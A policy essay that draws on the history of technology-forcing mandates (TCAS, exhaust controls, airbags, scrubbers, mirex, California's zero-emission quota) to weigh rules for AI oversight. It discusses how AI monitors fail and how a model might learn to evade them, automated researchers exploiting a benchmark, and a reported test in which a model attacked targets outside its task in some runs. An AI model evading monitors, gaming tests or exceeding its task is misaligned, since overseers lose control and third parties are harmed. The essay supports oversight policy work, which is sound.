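In early 1989 OTA studied the schedule at the request of a Senate subcommittee. It judged the technology sound but thought that some effects on pilots and controllers would appear only once many aircraft carried the device. According to OTA's *Implementing TCAS*, airlines had good reason to wait until 1991 to take delivery, since they could pay later and avoid buying units that soon needed changes. If they waited, the equipped share of the fleet might jump from under 10% to over 80% within 12 months. If a serious fault then emerged, airlines would have to modify nearly every aircraft. OTA proposed equipping 15% to 30% of the fleet, about 600 to 1,200 aircraft, during 1990.

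Congress largely agreed. Its *Public Law 101-236* (1989) ordered the FAA to run a one-year evaluation, starting by 30 December 1990, to collect safety and operating data from aircraft with TCAS II. It also let the FAA extend the installation deadline by up to two years for a safe and orderly transition. The FAA required airlines to equip 20% of their aircraft by the end of 1990 and all of them by the end of 1993. Congress's auditors at the GAO (1992) found that airlines had equipped 48% by the end of 1991.

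The new deadline was not postponed again. About a year after it passed, the journalist Ramon Lopez reported that every airliner with more than 30 seats flying in or into the United States had TCAS II, except Concorde, which was exempt for technical reasons. Unlike the carmakers' extensions, this one required airlines to equip a share of their aircraft early, so they could not wait for the final deadline.

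The evaluation, called the TCAS Transition Program, relied on voluntary reports from pilots and controllers. If a report pointed to a fault, analysts obtained the radar recording of the event. The FAA sent quarterly newsletters and reviewed the findings with airlines, unions and equipment manufacturers. The programme continued long after the required year, through two later versions of the software.

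### False alarms

In April 1991 the Los Angeles Times article *Safety System Gives Pilots False Alarms* reported that pilots had taken evasive action against aircraft that weren't there. The FAA attributed the false images to faint signals from distant aircraft. The fault affected one model, which made up about a third of the roughly 700 sets in use. Under the original schedule, many more aircraft might have carried that model before anyone noticed the fault.

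Other alarms concerned real aircraft that posed no danger. In an FAA survey of 2,400 pilots and 1,700 controllers, controllers complained that aircraft obeying TCAS strayed into other controllers' airspace (Flight Safety Foundation, 1992). Early trials had suggested that pilots would move about 300 feet on average (Flight Safety Foundation, 1993), but in service they often moved much further.

In December 1974, after a series of airliners flew into the ground, the FAA gave airlines one year to install a ground-proximity warning system, which alerts pilots when they are about to hit terrain. OTA calls this the closest precedent for the TCAS mandate. The technology was mature enough to require, but false alarms eroded pilots' confidence in it. The FAA extended the deadline by six months, and some airlines still took until the end of 1976. The crash rate then fell steeply. According to OTA,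 pilots in the later crashes had ignored the warning or turned the system off.

For TCAS, the standards committee corrected faults by revising the software.

| Version | Standard published | Main changes | American requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | September 1989 | First version in regular service | Met the original mandate |
| 6.04a | May 1993 | Fewer unnecessary alerts at low altitude and as aircraft levelled off; safer rules for orders to cross another aircraft's altitude | Compulsory by December 1994 |
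| 7.0 | December 1997 | Fewer orders and smaller changes of altitude; orders could reverse when both aircraft had TCAS | Voluntary at first, compulsory for new installations from 2005 |
| 7.1 | June 2008 | More reversals; clearer wording of some orders | FAA expected older versions to stay in use |

The FAA said the 1993 software dramatically reduced false alarms. Lincoln Laboratory (2018), which evaluated the system's software, reports that the FAA made that version compulsory to correct a potential safety problem. The FAA did not order airlines to replace working units with version 7.0, although Europe required that version from 2000. A mandate for a device therefore does not guarantee that every user gets the latest correction, and the regulator has to decide which updates to require.

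### Überlingen

In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing 71 people, 52 of them children. Both aircraft had TCAS, but one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction instead of the opposite order from TCAS, so both aircraft moved in the same vertical direction. The software needed to recognise this and reverse one of its orders, but version 7.0 did not always do so.

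The collision exposed a gap in the rules as well as in the software. One commenter on the FAA's 1987 proposal had argued that TCAS would work only if pilots were required to respond to it in a standard way. The FAA disagreed and left the pilot with final authority and full responsibility. In a near-collision over Japan in 2001, a pilot had also manoeuvred against a TCAS order.

Six years after Überlingen, the standards committee approved version 7.1, which added more reversals. The FAA expected the first units to enter service two or three years later. Training also helped, and the FAA reports that wrong-way responses have become rare.

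### ACAS X and the law in 2026

Collision risk has fallen by 90% since the mandate, partly because of TCAS, according to an FAA presentation cited by the aviation news site The Air Current. No American airliner was in a mid-air collision from 1993 until 29 January 2025, when a regional jet hit an Army helicopter near Washington at about 300 feet.

TCAS warned the jet's crew 19 seconds before impact but gave no instruction for avoiding the collision, because it gives none below 1,000 feet. Its designers had set that limit partly because older transponders could not show whether an aircraft was in the air or on the ground. Newer transponders can, but nobody had changed the limit. Although it prevented false alarms in the 1980s, it left the system weakest near airports, where the risk of collision is highest.

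The next generation, ACAS X, replaces fixed rules with tables that compare the risk of giving an order with the risk of giving none. It cuts unnecessary alerts by 65% and collision risk by 20%. Fewer alerts might also make pilots more likely to follow orders. The FAA said in 2025 that only 65% of pilots follow orders to climb and 70% follow orders to descend, though it said in an earlier booklet that most who don't respond can already see the other aircraft or are on a parallel approach.

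The FAA approved a standard for ACAS X in 2020, but by early 2026 it had not certified a commercial version, and the law still required only the older, inferior system. The safety board has recommended making ACAS X compulsory. The ROTOR Act, a Senate bill, would require most aircraft to carry receivers for other aircraft's position broadcasts and tell the FAA to plan for ACAS X. It failed in the House of Representatives by one vote in February 2026, when the House was preparing its own ALERT Act, with a narrower receiver requirement.

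### The same arithmetic for AI monitors

An AI monitor also searches for rare events in a large volume of harmless activity. Suppose a developer's agents take one million actions a day, and ten of them are real problems. The monitor catches 90% of the problems and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless actions. It then raises nine true alarms and about 1,000 false ones:

$$\frac{9}{9 + 1{,}000} \approx 0.9\%$$

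Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If staff spent ten minutes on each, they would need about 168 hours a day, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Catching all ten problems would add only one true alarm a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false ones. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about nine in a million.

These figures are invented, but the problem is general, and checking in stages, as OpenAI does, is a sensible response. If a second check dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept eight of the nine true ones, staff would see about 18 alarms a day but miss one more problem. The second check also has a harder job, because the only harmless actions it reviews are those the first check wrongly flagged, and a similar model may make the same mistake.

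If tired reviewers dismissed a third of the real alarms, they would stop six problems a day instead of nine. A developer can avoid this by having the monitor block actions automatically. But then false alarms would block customers' legitimate actions, and customers may rebel as drivers did against the seat-belt interlock. A law that set only a minimum catch rate would lead to more false alarms, since the easiest way to catch more problems is to flag more actions.

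### A trial period for AI monitors

A law modelled on the 1989 act would require developers to start monitoring part of their agents' work by an early date and report the results before the full requirement took effect. OTA wanted the first equipped aircraft to fly in every kind of airspace, including around the busiest airports. Developers could similarly monitor all of the riskiest work and a random sample of the rest. The random sample would show how often monitors interrupt ordinary customers, which a trial on dangerous work alone would not.

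Developers would report each alarm, what the reviewer decided and whether the decision later proved wrong. They would also need a way to find problems the monitor missed. For this, the TCAS programme had ground radar, which recorded aircraft whether or not TCAS gave an alert. An AI trial would need a separate log of commands and network connections that the agents could not alter.

Even with a log, random checks would rarely find a miss. In the example above, the monitor misses one problem a day, so a random check of 10,000 of that day's unflagged actions would have only a 1% chance of including it. Testers would have to plant problems instead. If they planted 100 and the monitor caught 90, its true catch rate would probably be between about 84% and 96%, at least for problems like the planted ones.

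Sharing the results would be riskier than it was in aviation. Pilots do not try to evade TCAS, but a capable model might learn from published failures how to avoid a monitor, especially if the reports ended up in its training data. Regulators could publish the overall rates and give the details only to developers' safety teams and approved testers. Developers would also have to trust that they would not be fined for honestly reporting a miss, or they would have reason to look less carefully for misses.

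The schedule would have to be much faster than that of TCAS, which took roughly three years to go from its first version in service to the compulsory correction. Because a monitor can do worse on a new model, each major release would need its own short trial, starting with limited use. The regulator would also need the power to require a correction by a set date, as the FAA did with version 6.04a. A developer could get more time if it kept monitoring the first share of its work and handed over the data.

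## Whether mandates create new methods or spread existing ones

Engineers had invented TCAS II before Congress required it, so the 1987 act forced only the work of finishing the software, certifying the system and installing it across the fleet.

New devices go through three stages: invention, when someone shows that the device can work; engineering, when firms make it cheap and reliable enough to sell; and adoption, when it comes into general use. Adoption may take longer than either of the others, and the stages overlap because users find faults that engineers then have to fix. Past mandates have been much better at promoting some of these stages than others, so a best-available requirement for AI oversight might not achieve all three.

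### Patents on cleaner exhaust

Lee, Veloso and Hounshell (2007), in *Linking Induced Technological Change, Competitiveness and Environmental Regulation*, used patents to measure how much invention the exhaust rules produced. They searched by U.S. patent office category and by combinations of seven keywords such as "catalytic converter", then read the abstracts to discard irrelevant results. This left 2,098 successful applications by firms between 1970 and 1998. They dated each patent by its application, which is closer to when the work took place than the grant is.

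Applications rose sharply in the early 1970s and began to fall in the middle of the decade. They stayed below 50 a year until the late 1980s, while the exhaust limits were no longer getting stricter. They rose again around the time California (1988) and Congress (1990) passed tougher laws.

To test whether the rules explained this pattern, Lee and colleagues fitted a negative binomial regression, a statistical model suited to counts. In simplified form, the number of patents they expected from firm $i$ in year $t$ was

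$$\exp\left(a_T + b_T\,C_{t-1} + d\,P_t + f_i\right)$$

Here $C_{t-1}$ is the estimated cost of emission-control equipment in the previous year, which stands in for how strict the rules were. $P_t$ is the number of patents on cars in general, and $f_i$ captures lasting differences between firms, such as how readily they patent. The model divides the 29 years into seven periods, labelled $T$, each with its own starting level $a_T$ and coefficient $b_T$. A positive $b_T$ means patenting rose with the cost of complying.

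Across all firms, $b_T$ was 0.061 for 1970–73 and 0.003 for 1990–93, both statistically significant. The results remained significant when the researchers looked only at the fifteen firms with the most patents and allowed for differences between them. They also held when the researchers replaced the previous year's cost with an average of the previous three. Lee and colleagues conclude that rules demanding more than current technology can deliver stimulate invention, and that the stricter 1970 law stimulated more than the 1990 law.

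The timing of the patents is better evidence that regulation prompted invention than the coefficients are. Lee and colleagues assumed that the cost of the equipment stayed flat from 1970 to 1972 and again from the mid-1980s until 1994. Because cost varied so little within either period, the model can identify when firms patented most, but it can hardly test whether patenting followed cost from year to year. The burst of patents in the early 1970s is still hard to explain without the 1970 law. The cause of the later burst is less clear, because American inventors were filing more patents of every kind by then.

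The coefficient for 1978–81 was slightly negative (−0.009). Lee and colleagues suggest that Congress weakened the incentive when it postponed the limits in 1977. Their other explanation is that the industry had already developed the three-way catalyst by the mid-1970s and doubted only that it could perfect the device in time. If so, invention slowed because it had largely succeeded, and firms spent the extra years on engineering. Patent counts can't distinguish between these explanations. The effect is also no longer statistically significant in the comparison of the fifteen leading firms, so it is weak evidence that delay discouraged invention.

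Carmakers and their suppliers both responded in the early 1970s and the early 1990s. Suppliers applied for about 37 patents a year on average and carmakers for about 31, and carmakers with a larger share of the American market tended to patent more. Six leading American firms, including GM, Ford and the catalyst maker Engelhard, also patented more under the 1970 law, even after the researchers accounted for foreign firms' patents. That advantage, which was gone by the 1990s, offers limited support for the business scholar Michael Porter's theory that strict rules at home can make a country's firms more competitive.

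### Airbag patents without airbags

Judged by patents alone, the airbag mandate would also have looked like a success. Lee and colleagues compared the exhaust and safety rules and found 6,357 car-safety patents between 1968 and 1998, on subjects from brakes to theft prevention. Their numbers followed much the same pattern as the exhaust patents, peaking in the 1970s, declining in the 1980s and recovering in the 1990s. Among them, airbag patents rose with the cost of complying with safety rules, while seat-belt patents did not.

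But airbags came into general use only much later. The passive-protection rule therefore led to invention and some engineering in the 1970s, but very little adoption. Lee and colleagues take their result as evidence against John Graham's view that market demand brought in the airbag. Both claims can be true, because Graham was explaining why carmakers finally sold airbags, not why engineers had worked on them. The cost figures also include airbags once carmakers had fitted them, so the 1990s figures partly reflect what buyers wanted.

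Patents are also an imperfect measure of progress because firms don't patent everything, and most patents are worth far less than the best ones. A firm that patents more exhaust devices may have taken engineers away from other research, which Lee and colleagues could not check. Their model for the safety comparison also found no significant link between compliance cost and exhaust patents, apparently because it averaged the quiet 1980s together with the busy decades on either side. Their results support the idea that rules affect invention, but depend too much on how the researchers divide up the years to give a reliable estimate of how much.

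### Water rules and the spread of existing equipment

Some rules that Congress described as technology-forcing produced very little new technology. In 1972 it amended the federal water pollution law to make factories install better-than-average controls within five years and the best controls within ten. McGarity (1994), in *Radical Technology-Forcing in Environmental Regulation*, reports that this greatly reduced industrial discharges of ordinary pollutants. But he also reports, citing a 1977 study by the legal scholar D. Bruce La Pierre, that factories met nearly all of the first set of standards, and most of the second, by adding existing equipment at the end of the pipe. McGarity concludes that such rules can bring the slowest firms up to date but rarely change the technology itself.

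The EPA first works out what currently available technology can do for an industry and then sets the standard, as Wagner explains in *The Triumph of Technology-Based Standards*. A standard set this way will usually spread existing equipment rather than create new methods.

Firms also have little reason to look for anything better when a rule costs them all about the same, because the whole industry can pass the cost on to its customers. Hart (2018), in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, a review of the research, gives the example of American rules from the 1990s on chlorine use in paper-making. The water rules still made rivers cleaner, because they led many factories to install equipment they would not otherwise have bought.

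### Scrubbers: cheaper before they were better

A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain, by passing a power station's exhaust gas through a substance that absorbs it, usually limestone mixed with water. London power stations had used the method as early as 1926, but until the 1970s most generating companies relied on tall chimneys or cleaner coal. Under the 1970 Clean Air Act, the EPA set limits for new plants based on the best technology that someone had "adequately demonstrated". In 1977 Congress required most new coal plants to remove 90% of their sulphur dioxide, which in practice meant using a scrubber. It did so partly to protect miners of high-sulphur coal, whose customers might otherwise have switched to cleaner coal.

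The number of American companies selling scrubbers grew from one to sixteen during the 1970s. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, traced the technology through patents, government research budgets, conference papers, cost records and interviews. They found that regulation, and even the expectation of it, stimulated more invention than public research spending did. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2004) also found that, as more plants installed scrubbers, existing ones became cheaper to run, and new ones became cheaper to build and more effective.

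Scrubbers existed before the rule, but the rule brought about a good deal of innovation after adoption had begun. The kind of innovation depended on how the rule worked. Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, matched patents to data on individual plants' costs and the share of sulphur dioxide their scrubbers removed. Patents from before 1990 lowered running costs but did not help scrubbers remove more sulphur dioxide, while patents granted in the 1990s lowered costs and improved removal.

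Popp argues that a plant required to remove 90% gained nothing by removing 95%, whereas a scrubber that cost less to run saved it money every year. In 1990 Congress replaced the 90% requirement with tradable permits, so a plant could earn money by cutting its emissions further and selling the permits it no longer needed.

Permit trading did not increase invention overall. Patents on sulphur dioxide control peaked before trading began, and Legal Planet's *Pollution Markets Haven't Stimulated Innovation* (2012) describes later research in which Taylor found that American permit markets had not stimulated innovation and might have slowed it. Permits were cheaper than analysts had expected, partly because companies found ways to cut emissions without scrubbers. In 1995 about 55% of the reductions came from changing fuel, mostly to low-sulphur coal, which reduced demand for scrubbers. The permit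 market therefore seems to have reduced the amount of scrubber research but improved its direction.

### California's zero-emission cars

In 1990 California's air regulator adopted a much more ambitious rule. It required that, from 1998, 2% of the cars the largest carmakers sold in the state produce no exhaust emissions, rising to 10% by 2003. The rule was formally a performance standard, but in practice it called for battery cars, and nobody had a battery that would give an ordinary car an acceptable range at an acceptable price.

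Carmakers fought the quota, and in 1996 the state dropped the requirements for 1998 to 2002. It later revised the rest several times, in part to give credit for very clean cars that still burned petrol. Hart calls the original rule a good example of overreach, which brought a decade of lobbying and litigation but few new vehicles. In his account, firms try to innovate only when they see a promising route to an affordable solution. Otherwise, fighting the rule is often the cheapest alternative.

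Lee and colleagues judge the quota more kindly, saying that it induced work on electric cars and hastened the development of hybrids and other unusually clean vehicles. It may well have kept research going that carmakers would otherwise have abandoned. But it didn't produce the missing part, the lithium-ion battery, on time. Sony first sold that battery in 1991 for consumer electronics, and it took many more years to become cheap enough for cars. Electric cars and plug-in hybrids together passed 10% of California's new-car sales only around 2021, some 18 years after the original deadline.

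In 2022 California again set an ambitious date, adopting a rule under which all new cars sold there from 2035 would have to be zero-emission, apart from a limited share of plug-in hybrids. This time the cars existed and many people were buying them, so the rule was mainly meant to speed up adoption. It was politically vulnerable because California needs federal permission to set its own car standards. In June 2025 President Trump signed a congressional resolution that cancelled the permission for this rule, and California sued to restore it.

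### Mirex: a ban with no substitute

Mirex was a pesticide used to kill fire ants, an aggressive imported species in the American South. The Department of Agriculture sprayed it from bombers over hundreds of counties. In the mid-1970s the EPA considered banning mirex because it caused cancer in laboratory mice and a survey had found it in the body fat of many people in the treated states. The only other pesticide registered for fire ants was chlordane, which the EPA was also trying to cancel.

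Agriculture officials feared that fire ants would spread across the South and Midwest. Lawyers for the EPA and the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, replied that companies would develop something to kill the ants if the problem were serious enough, but not while the government was giving mirex away. In 1976 the parties agreed to phase out mirex over two years, and well before that period ended, four companies had applied to register substitutes. McGarity reports that 15 years later fire ants were still a nuisance, but their range had barely grown and landowners could choose among several products.

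He calls this approach "radical technology-forcing", meaning that the government bans something harmful and trusts industry to find a replacement. The EPA was more cautious with chlordane, which it let stay in use against termites because its staff doubted that a substitute would arrive soon. Thousands more people were exposed as a result.

The Mirex ban is weaker evidence that mandates prompt invention than it first appears. A company needs test data before it can register a pesticide, so four applications within two years suggest that some of the compounds already existed and that the ban gave firms a reason to finish them. Chemical companies also routinely search for new compounds, and Hart notes that they spend a larger share of their revenue on research than most manufacturers. The phase-out of CFCs, the refrigerants and aerosol gases that damage the ozone layer, went well for a similar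 reason, because manufacturers expected to find compounds that could be used directly in existing air conditioners.

McGarity himself limits the method to cases where a single substance or activity causes the problem and where society can tolerate the result if no replacement appears. Society could tolerate a few more years of fire ants, but Congress would not risk leaving the country without cars when some environmentalists wanted to ban the internal combustion engine in the early 1970s. He also warns that exemptions create their own supporters. The EPA gave small refineries more time to reduce the lead in petrol, and new businesses called "blenders" used the exemption to add leaded petrol to cheap low-octane fuel they bought abroad. The blenders then joined the small refineries in resisting the end of leaded petrol.

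### How far beyond practice a rule can reach

The table compares what existed when each rule was made with what followed.

| Requirement | State of the technology | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Water pollution controls, 1972 | In use at the better factories | Wide adoption, little new technology |
| Power-plant scrubbers, 1971 and 1977 | In use since 1926, with one American supplier | Wide adoption, then lower costs |
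| TCAS II, 1987 | Design complete, airline trials under way | On all large airliners in six years |
| Limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, 1970 | Converters worked in tests | Converters on sale in four years, full limits met in about ten |
| Passive protection, 1970 | Airbag prototypes | Patents and a small production run, general use about 20 years later |
| Limit on nitrogen oxides, 1970 | No practical method | Three-way catalyst in about ten years, to a weaker limit |
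| End of mirex, 1976 | No acceptable substitute on sale | Four applications for substitutes within two years |
| Zero-emission quota, 1990 | Batteries too weak and too expensive | Quota cut back, 10% share reached about 18 years late |

Rules brought new devices into use fairly reliably when a working version already existed and engineers could say what was wrong with it. For the catalytic converter, the remaining problems were durability, lead in the fuel and mass production. These were hard, but firms knew what they had to solve and could measure their progress. The airbag was at a similar stage, but a deadline that kept moving held it back for most of the time.

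When nobody had a working version, the results varied much more. Pesticide makers had many compounds to try, so the failure of one didn't matter much. Carmakers in 1990 needed one component, a far better battery, and no amount of pressure could guarantee that it would appear by 1998. A regulator considering such a rule therefore has to ask how many plausible routes could lead to a solution, and what will happen if they all fail.

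### Which AI oversight methods a deadline could deliver

A rule could spread monitoring of agents' actions more easily than any of the other oversight methods ranked earlier by readiness. OpenAI already runs it on its most capable models, so a requirement would lead other developers to adopt an existing method, as the water law did with the slower factories. A rule could also spread monitoring of written reasoning, as long as models keep producing reasoning that a monitor can use.

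A fixed minimum catch rate for monitors would give developers the same incentive that power companies had before 1990, to meet the standard at lower cost. Cheaper monitoring would be useful because cost is one of the main reasons for a developer to skip it. If the regulator also wanted monitors that catch more, it would have to reward developers for exceeding the minimum, for example by letting those with better monitors release a model to more customers sooner.

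AI review of finished work is already in use but needs more engineering. A deadline could plausibly get developers to build reviewers that check programs spread over many files, test them with planted flaws and reduce their false alarms. These are engineering problems, as the catalytic converter's durability was in 1970. The deadline might not produce a weaker reviewer that can still catch a much stronger model, because in the code game the attacker gained more from extra ability than the reviewer did.

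The effect of a mandate on weak-to-strong training is harder to predict. Scores have improved quickly, which suggests that many ideas remain untried, and developers have the money and staff to try them. A rule might therefore speed up the work, as the mirex ban did for pesticides. But testing whether a new pesticide killed ants was easy, whereas automated researchers have raised weak-to-strong scores partly by exploiting the test. A developer could therefore meet a deadline with a method that doesn't work on the models that matter.

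Making debate dependable when the debaters are far more capable than the judge still requires a discovery, because nobody has identified a list of faults that, once fixed, would be enough. Requiring debate by a fixed date would be closer to California's 1990 quota for zero-emission vehicles than to the emissions standards that put catalytic converters in cars. Developers might respond by lobbying against the rule, or by adopting a form of debate that satisfies inspectors but adds no protection.

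Lawmakers could instead copy the mirex ban and prohibit systems that developers cannot yet supervise. They might, for instance, give developers two years to stop deploying agents whose reasoning no monitor can read, unless the developer can show another way to supervise them. Nobody would have to predict which method will work. The rule fits McGarity's conditions fairly well, because it would target a single practice, and if no substitute appeared, customers could keep using models whose reasoning remained readable. The main drawback would be losing whatever performance the unreadable designs offer.

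## The role of independent suppliers

The companies that offered substitutes for mirex stood to profit from the ban, but carmakers had no such interest in cleaner exhaust. Johnson's *Regulating and Re-regulating the Automobile* cites Phil Myers, president of the Society of Automotive Engineers, who wrote in 1970 that individual buyers would not choose to spend more on a cleaner car. A device that cut pollution therefore added to a carmaker's costs without adding to its sales.

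A suspension clause gives a regulated firm a further reason to hope that no solution exists. If the regulator can postpone a deadline only when the technology is unavailable, a firm that makes the technology work loses its case for postponement. Success also makes stricter rules more likely later, because the regulator learns what the firm can do, a problem economists call the ratchet effect. The effect is weaker for a firm that is ahead of its rivals, since a tough standard may cost them more.

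Delaying a regulation can save the regulated companies money but reduce sales for suppliers of the required technology. The National Academy of Sciences estimated that emission controls would cost $160 a car and the catalyst $57. At those prices, a year's delay on ten million cars would save carmakers and their customers up to $1.6 billion and cost the catalyst makers up to $570 million in sales.

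The supplier also has its own test results. Without them, a regulator judging whether a device works must rely largely on firms that would rather not install it. The supplier has reason to exaggerate how ready its product is, but when both sides publish results, the regulator can see exactly what they disagree about.

### The smog case of 1969

Carmakers first studied exhaust pollution together. In 1955 the big American companies formed a joint committee through their trade association and agreed to share patents on control devices. Two years later the committee's researchers called the oxidation catalyst the most promising way to remove hydrocarbons, but warned readers not to expect it on cars soon. *Case Study of the Innovation Process* (Dexter, 1979), written for the Department of Transportation, lists the problems the researchers had found, including heat, noise, size and the lead in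 petrol.

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, alleging that they had cooperated to slow pollution control. According to Time, the government said the companies had agreed to a one-year delay of a cheap device that feeds unburned petrol from the crankcase back into the engine. It also accused executives of lying when they called it "technologically impossible" to fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models. The government said the carmakers fitted the controls only because outside companies had developed similar ones.

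The suit also alleged that the carmakers had used their patent-sharing agreement to hold down what they paid outsiders. An inventor can normally make buyers compete for a patent, but if the four main American carmakers agree on what it is worth, the inventor in effect faces a single buyer, and investors have little reason to fund the next device.

The case never reached trial. A grand jury had spent eighteen months on the evidence without returning an indictment, and the companies, which denied wrongdoing, settled in October 1969. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970), the federal court in Los Angeles explained that states, counties and cities wanted to join the case to claim triple damages. Some wanted the settlement to include an admission of liability, but the companies refused to settle on those terms.

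No court decided whether carmakers conspired against pollution controls. Mother Jones (2000) presents the conspiracy as fact, citing a Justice Department memo obtained by the congressman Phil Burton that it says shows carmakers conspired while lying to officials. But the memo was the prosecutors' view of evidence that no jury weighed.

The record in California is firmer. Dexter explains that a 1963 state law required new cars to have exhaust controls within a year after the state certified that practical, affordable ones existed, whoever made them. In March 1964 the carmakers told the state that they could not fit such controls before the 1967 models. In June the state certified four devices made by independent suppliers, and by August the carmakers had found that they could fit controls to the 1966 models. They may have worked faster to avoid having to buy other companies' products, but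 the date they gave in March was not a technical limit.

The settlement was meant to allow useful cooperation between carmakers while preventing the harmful kind. According to ELR's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), a case summary, it stopped the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from presenting a united front to regulators. The court's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) loosened these terms to let them submit joint statements and do lawful joint research. It still barred any agreement to delay installing a device or to stop a company from giving regulators its own view. Carmakers also had to license the older shared patents free to anyone who asked.

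### Catalyst makers against their customers

The same month as the lawsuit, Charles Heinen, Chrysler's director of emission control, presented engineers with a paper called "We've done the job—What's next?" He argued that further emission cuts would cost $10 billion and probably increase fuel use. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry*, contrasts him with Myers, who wanted standards that would tighten as the technology improved.

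Several outside companies had an interest in proving Heinen wrong. Universal Oil Products (UOP), which made catalysts for oil refineries, had been working on car converters since 1957. W. R. Grace, a chemical company, had submitted one of the devices that California certified in 1964. Engelhard, a precious-metals company, supplied the platinum coating that catalyzes the reactions, and Corning, a glass and ceramics maker, produced the honeycomb that holds it.

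Carmakers may have turned down outside suppliers' devices in 1964 because they wanted to control a part of the car that the law was about to make compulsory. Price does not explain the decision, since Dexter reports that only Chrysler's own system was cheaper than the outside devices, while those of GM, Ford and American Motors cost the same.

At the EPA's hearings in 1972, carmakers said the technology for the 1975 limits was not available for mass production. Engelhard said its converter had met the limits in a 25,000-mile road test, and that it saw no reason the device would not last the required 50,000. Later that year it announced a full 50,000-mile run.

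Ford had developed the converter with Engelhard, but disputed both results. Engelhard had used lead-free petrol and a special oil that left no ash, and Ford said neither would be on sale in 1975. Ford also objected that the longer test had not followed the EPA's driving cycle. These were fair criticisms, and Engelhard's results did not prove that Ford could sell millions of compliant cars. But the results narrowed the dispute from a general claim of impossibility to fuel, oil and test procedure. The EPA could act on fuel, and it ordered oil companies to sell unleaded petrol.

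The supply contracts were as informative as the test data. While Ford was questioning Engelhard's tests, it agreed to buy up to 60% of its converters from Engelhard for model years 1975 to 1977. Ford would have had little reason to do this if it expected the converters to fail, although it might have wanted insurance in case the EPA held firm.

A supplier that contradicted a customer risked losing its business. Engelhard officials told the EPA that Chrysler had replaced their company with UOP to punish it for saying publicly that converters could work. Chrysler said its reasons were economic. Dexter thinks Engelhard could speak out because it was large, profitable in its other markets and sold carmakers no other products that they could stop buying. UOP was smaller and won business by being a dependable supplier. A regulator therefore benefits when at least one supplier can withstand losing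 a customer.

By 1973 GM had an interest in keeping the rule. One observer estimated that GM had spent $215 million on converters. When Ford and Chrysler asked Congress to freeze the 1974 limits for several years, GM testified that converters were ready for its 1975 cars and would save enough fuel to pay for themselves. Congress kept the interim limits. Chrysler then fitted converters to 75% of its 1975 cars, and UOP supplied all the catalysts.

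### The three-way catalyst

Outside firms contributed even more to the three-way catalyst, which also removes nitrogen oxides. UOP proposed one in 1973, the year the EPA suspended the nitrogen oxide limit for lack of progress. In early 1975, GM's vice-president for environmental affairs still called the device "a theoretical possibility".

Engelhard made the catalyst, using about five parts of platinum to one of rhodium. Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts, supplied the fuel injection and the oxygen sensor that control the mixture of air and fuel. Volvo and Saab provided the cars, but Dexter credits them with comparatively little of the engineering.

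On 2 June 1976 California's air regulator announced that a Volvo with this system had met the strictest limits in the 1970 law. Four test cars averaged 0.17 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile, after adjustment for 50,000 miles of wear, against a limit of 0.40. They also used less fuel than the Volvos sold in other states.

The announcement came while Congress was considering whether to postpone the limits until 1985 and perhaps drop the one on nitrogen oxides. Ford's chief of car engineering called it "half a press release". Critics pointed out that California's test was easier than the EPA's, that the sensor had to be replaced every 15,000 miles, and that nobody had shown that the system would work on the six- and eight-cylinder engines in most American cars. Some also doubted that the world had enough rhodium.

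Dexter believes the Volvo probably did much to keep the federal limits as strict as they were, although the 1977 law relaxed the nitrogen oxide limit. The car disproved the claim that no car could meet the original nitrogen oxide limit, but it left open whether American carmakers could meet it across all their models by 1978.

Volvo's motives were commercial. Swedish wages and the krona were rising, so it needed something to justify its prices in America, and it was too small to expect to influence Congress. GM and Ford could realistically lobby instead of doing the engineering. A rule that covers foreign firms as well as domestic ones may therefore bring in companies with less to gain from fighting it.

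### Airbags and collision avoidance

Airbags also came from suppliers. Eaton, Yale & Towne, a maker of vehicle parts, worked on them with Ford in the late 1960s, and a company run by the engineer Allen Breed developed a crash sensor. But an airbag is harder than a converter to demonstrate without the carmaker's help, because when it must fire depends on how the car's body crumples, and its shape depends on the steering wheel, dashboard and seats.

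Airbag suppliers also depended on a deadline that kept moving. When GM gave up its programme, nobody else was buying airbags in large numbers. The insurer State Farm, not an airbag maker, took the 1981 cancellation of the requirement to court.

The FAA paid for much of the TCAS development that private companies would not fund alone. The equipment had to meet a published standard that any manufacturer could use, and Honeywell, Bendix and Collins all built units. Airlines do not make their own avionics, so they had no rival technology to protect.

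Regulators should not rely on a supplier's word alone. If the FAA had accepted the manufacturers' staged encounters of the early 1970s as proof that their collision-avoidance devices worked, it would have required a device that gave false alarms, which pilots would have learned to ignore.

### Who sells AI oversight in 2026

Many outside organisations look for problems in AI models, but few sell ways to fix them. METR measures what models can do and investigates incidents. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models before release. Apollo Research looks for signs that models deceive their users. Goodfire and Martian work on interpretability, or explaining a model's behaviour from its internal activity.

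METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Taxpayers fund the institute. These arrangements protect their independence, but neither body would earn more if a law made monitoring compulsory. Commercial auditors would be less independent, because the firm they audit usually pays them and can replace them. Engelhard was unusual because it stood to profit from a strict rule and could survive losing a customer.

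Outsiders' access depends mostly on the developer's consent, but it can be extensive. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) reports that the institute tested Astra before release with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

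OpenAI's own test with tempting targets had suggested the opposite, since only Sol went after them. The tasks and conditions differed, so one result does not refute the other. But a regulator with only OpenAI's figures would have had no reason to think that Astra might be the worse of the two. The institute's result played the same part as Engelhard's road tests, with the large difference that it revealed a problem rather than a solution.

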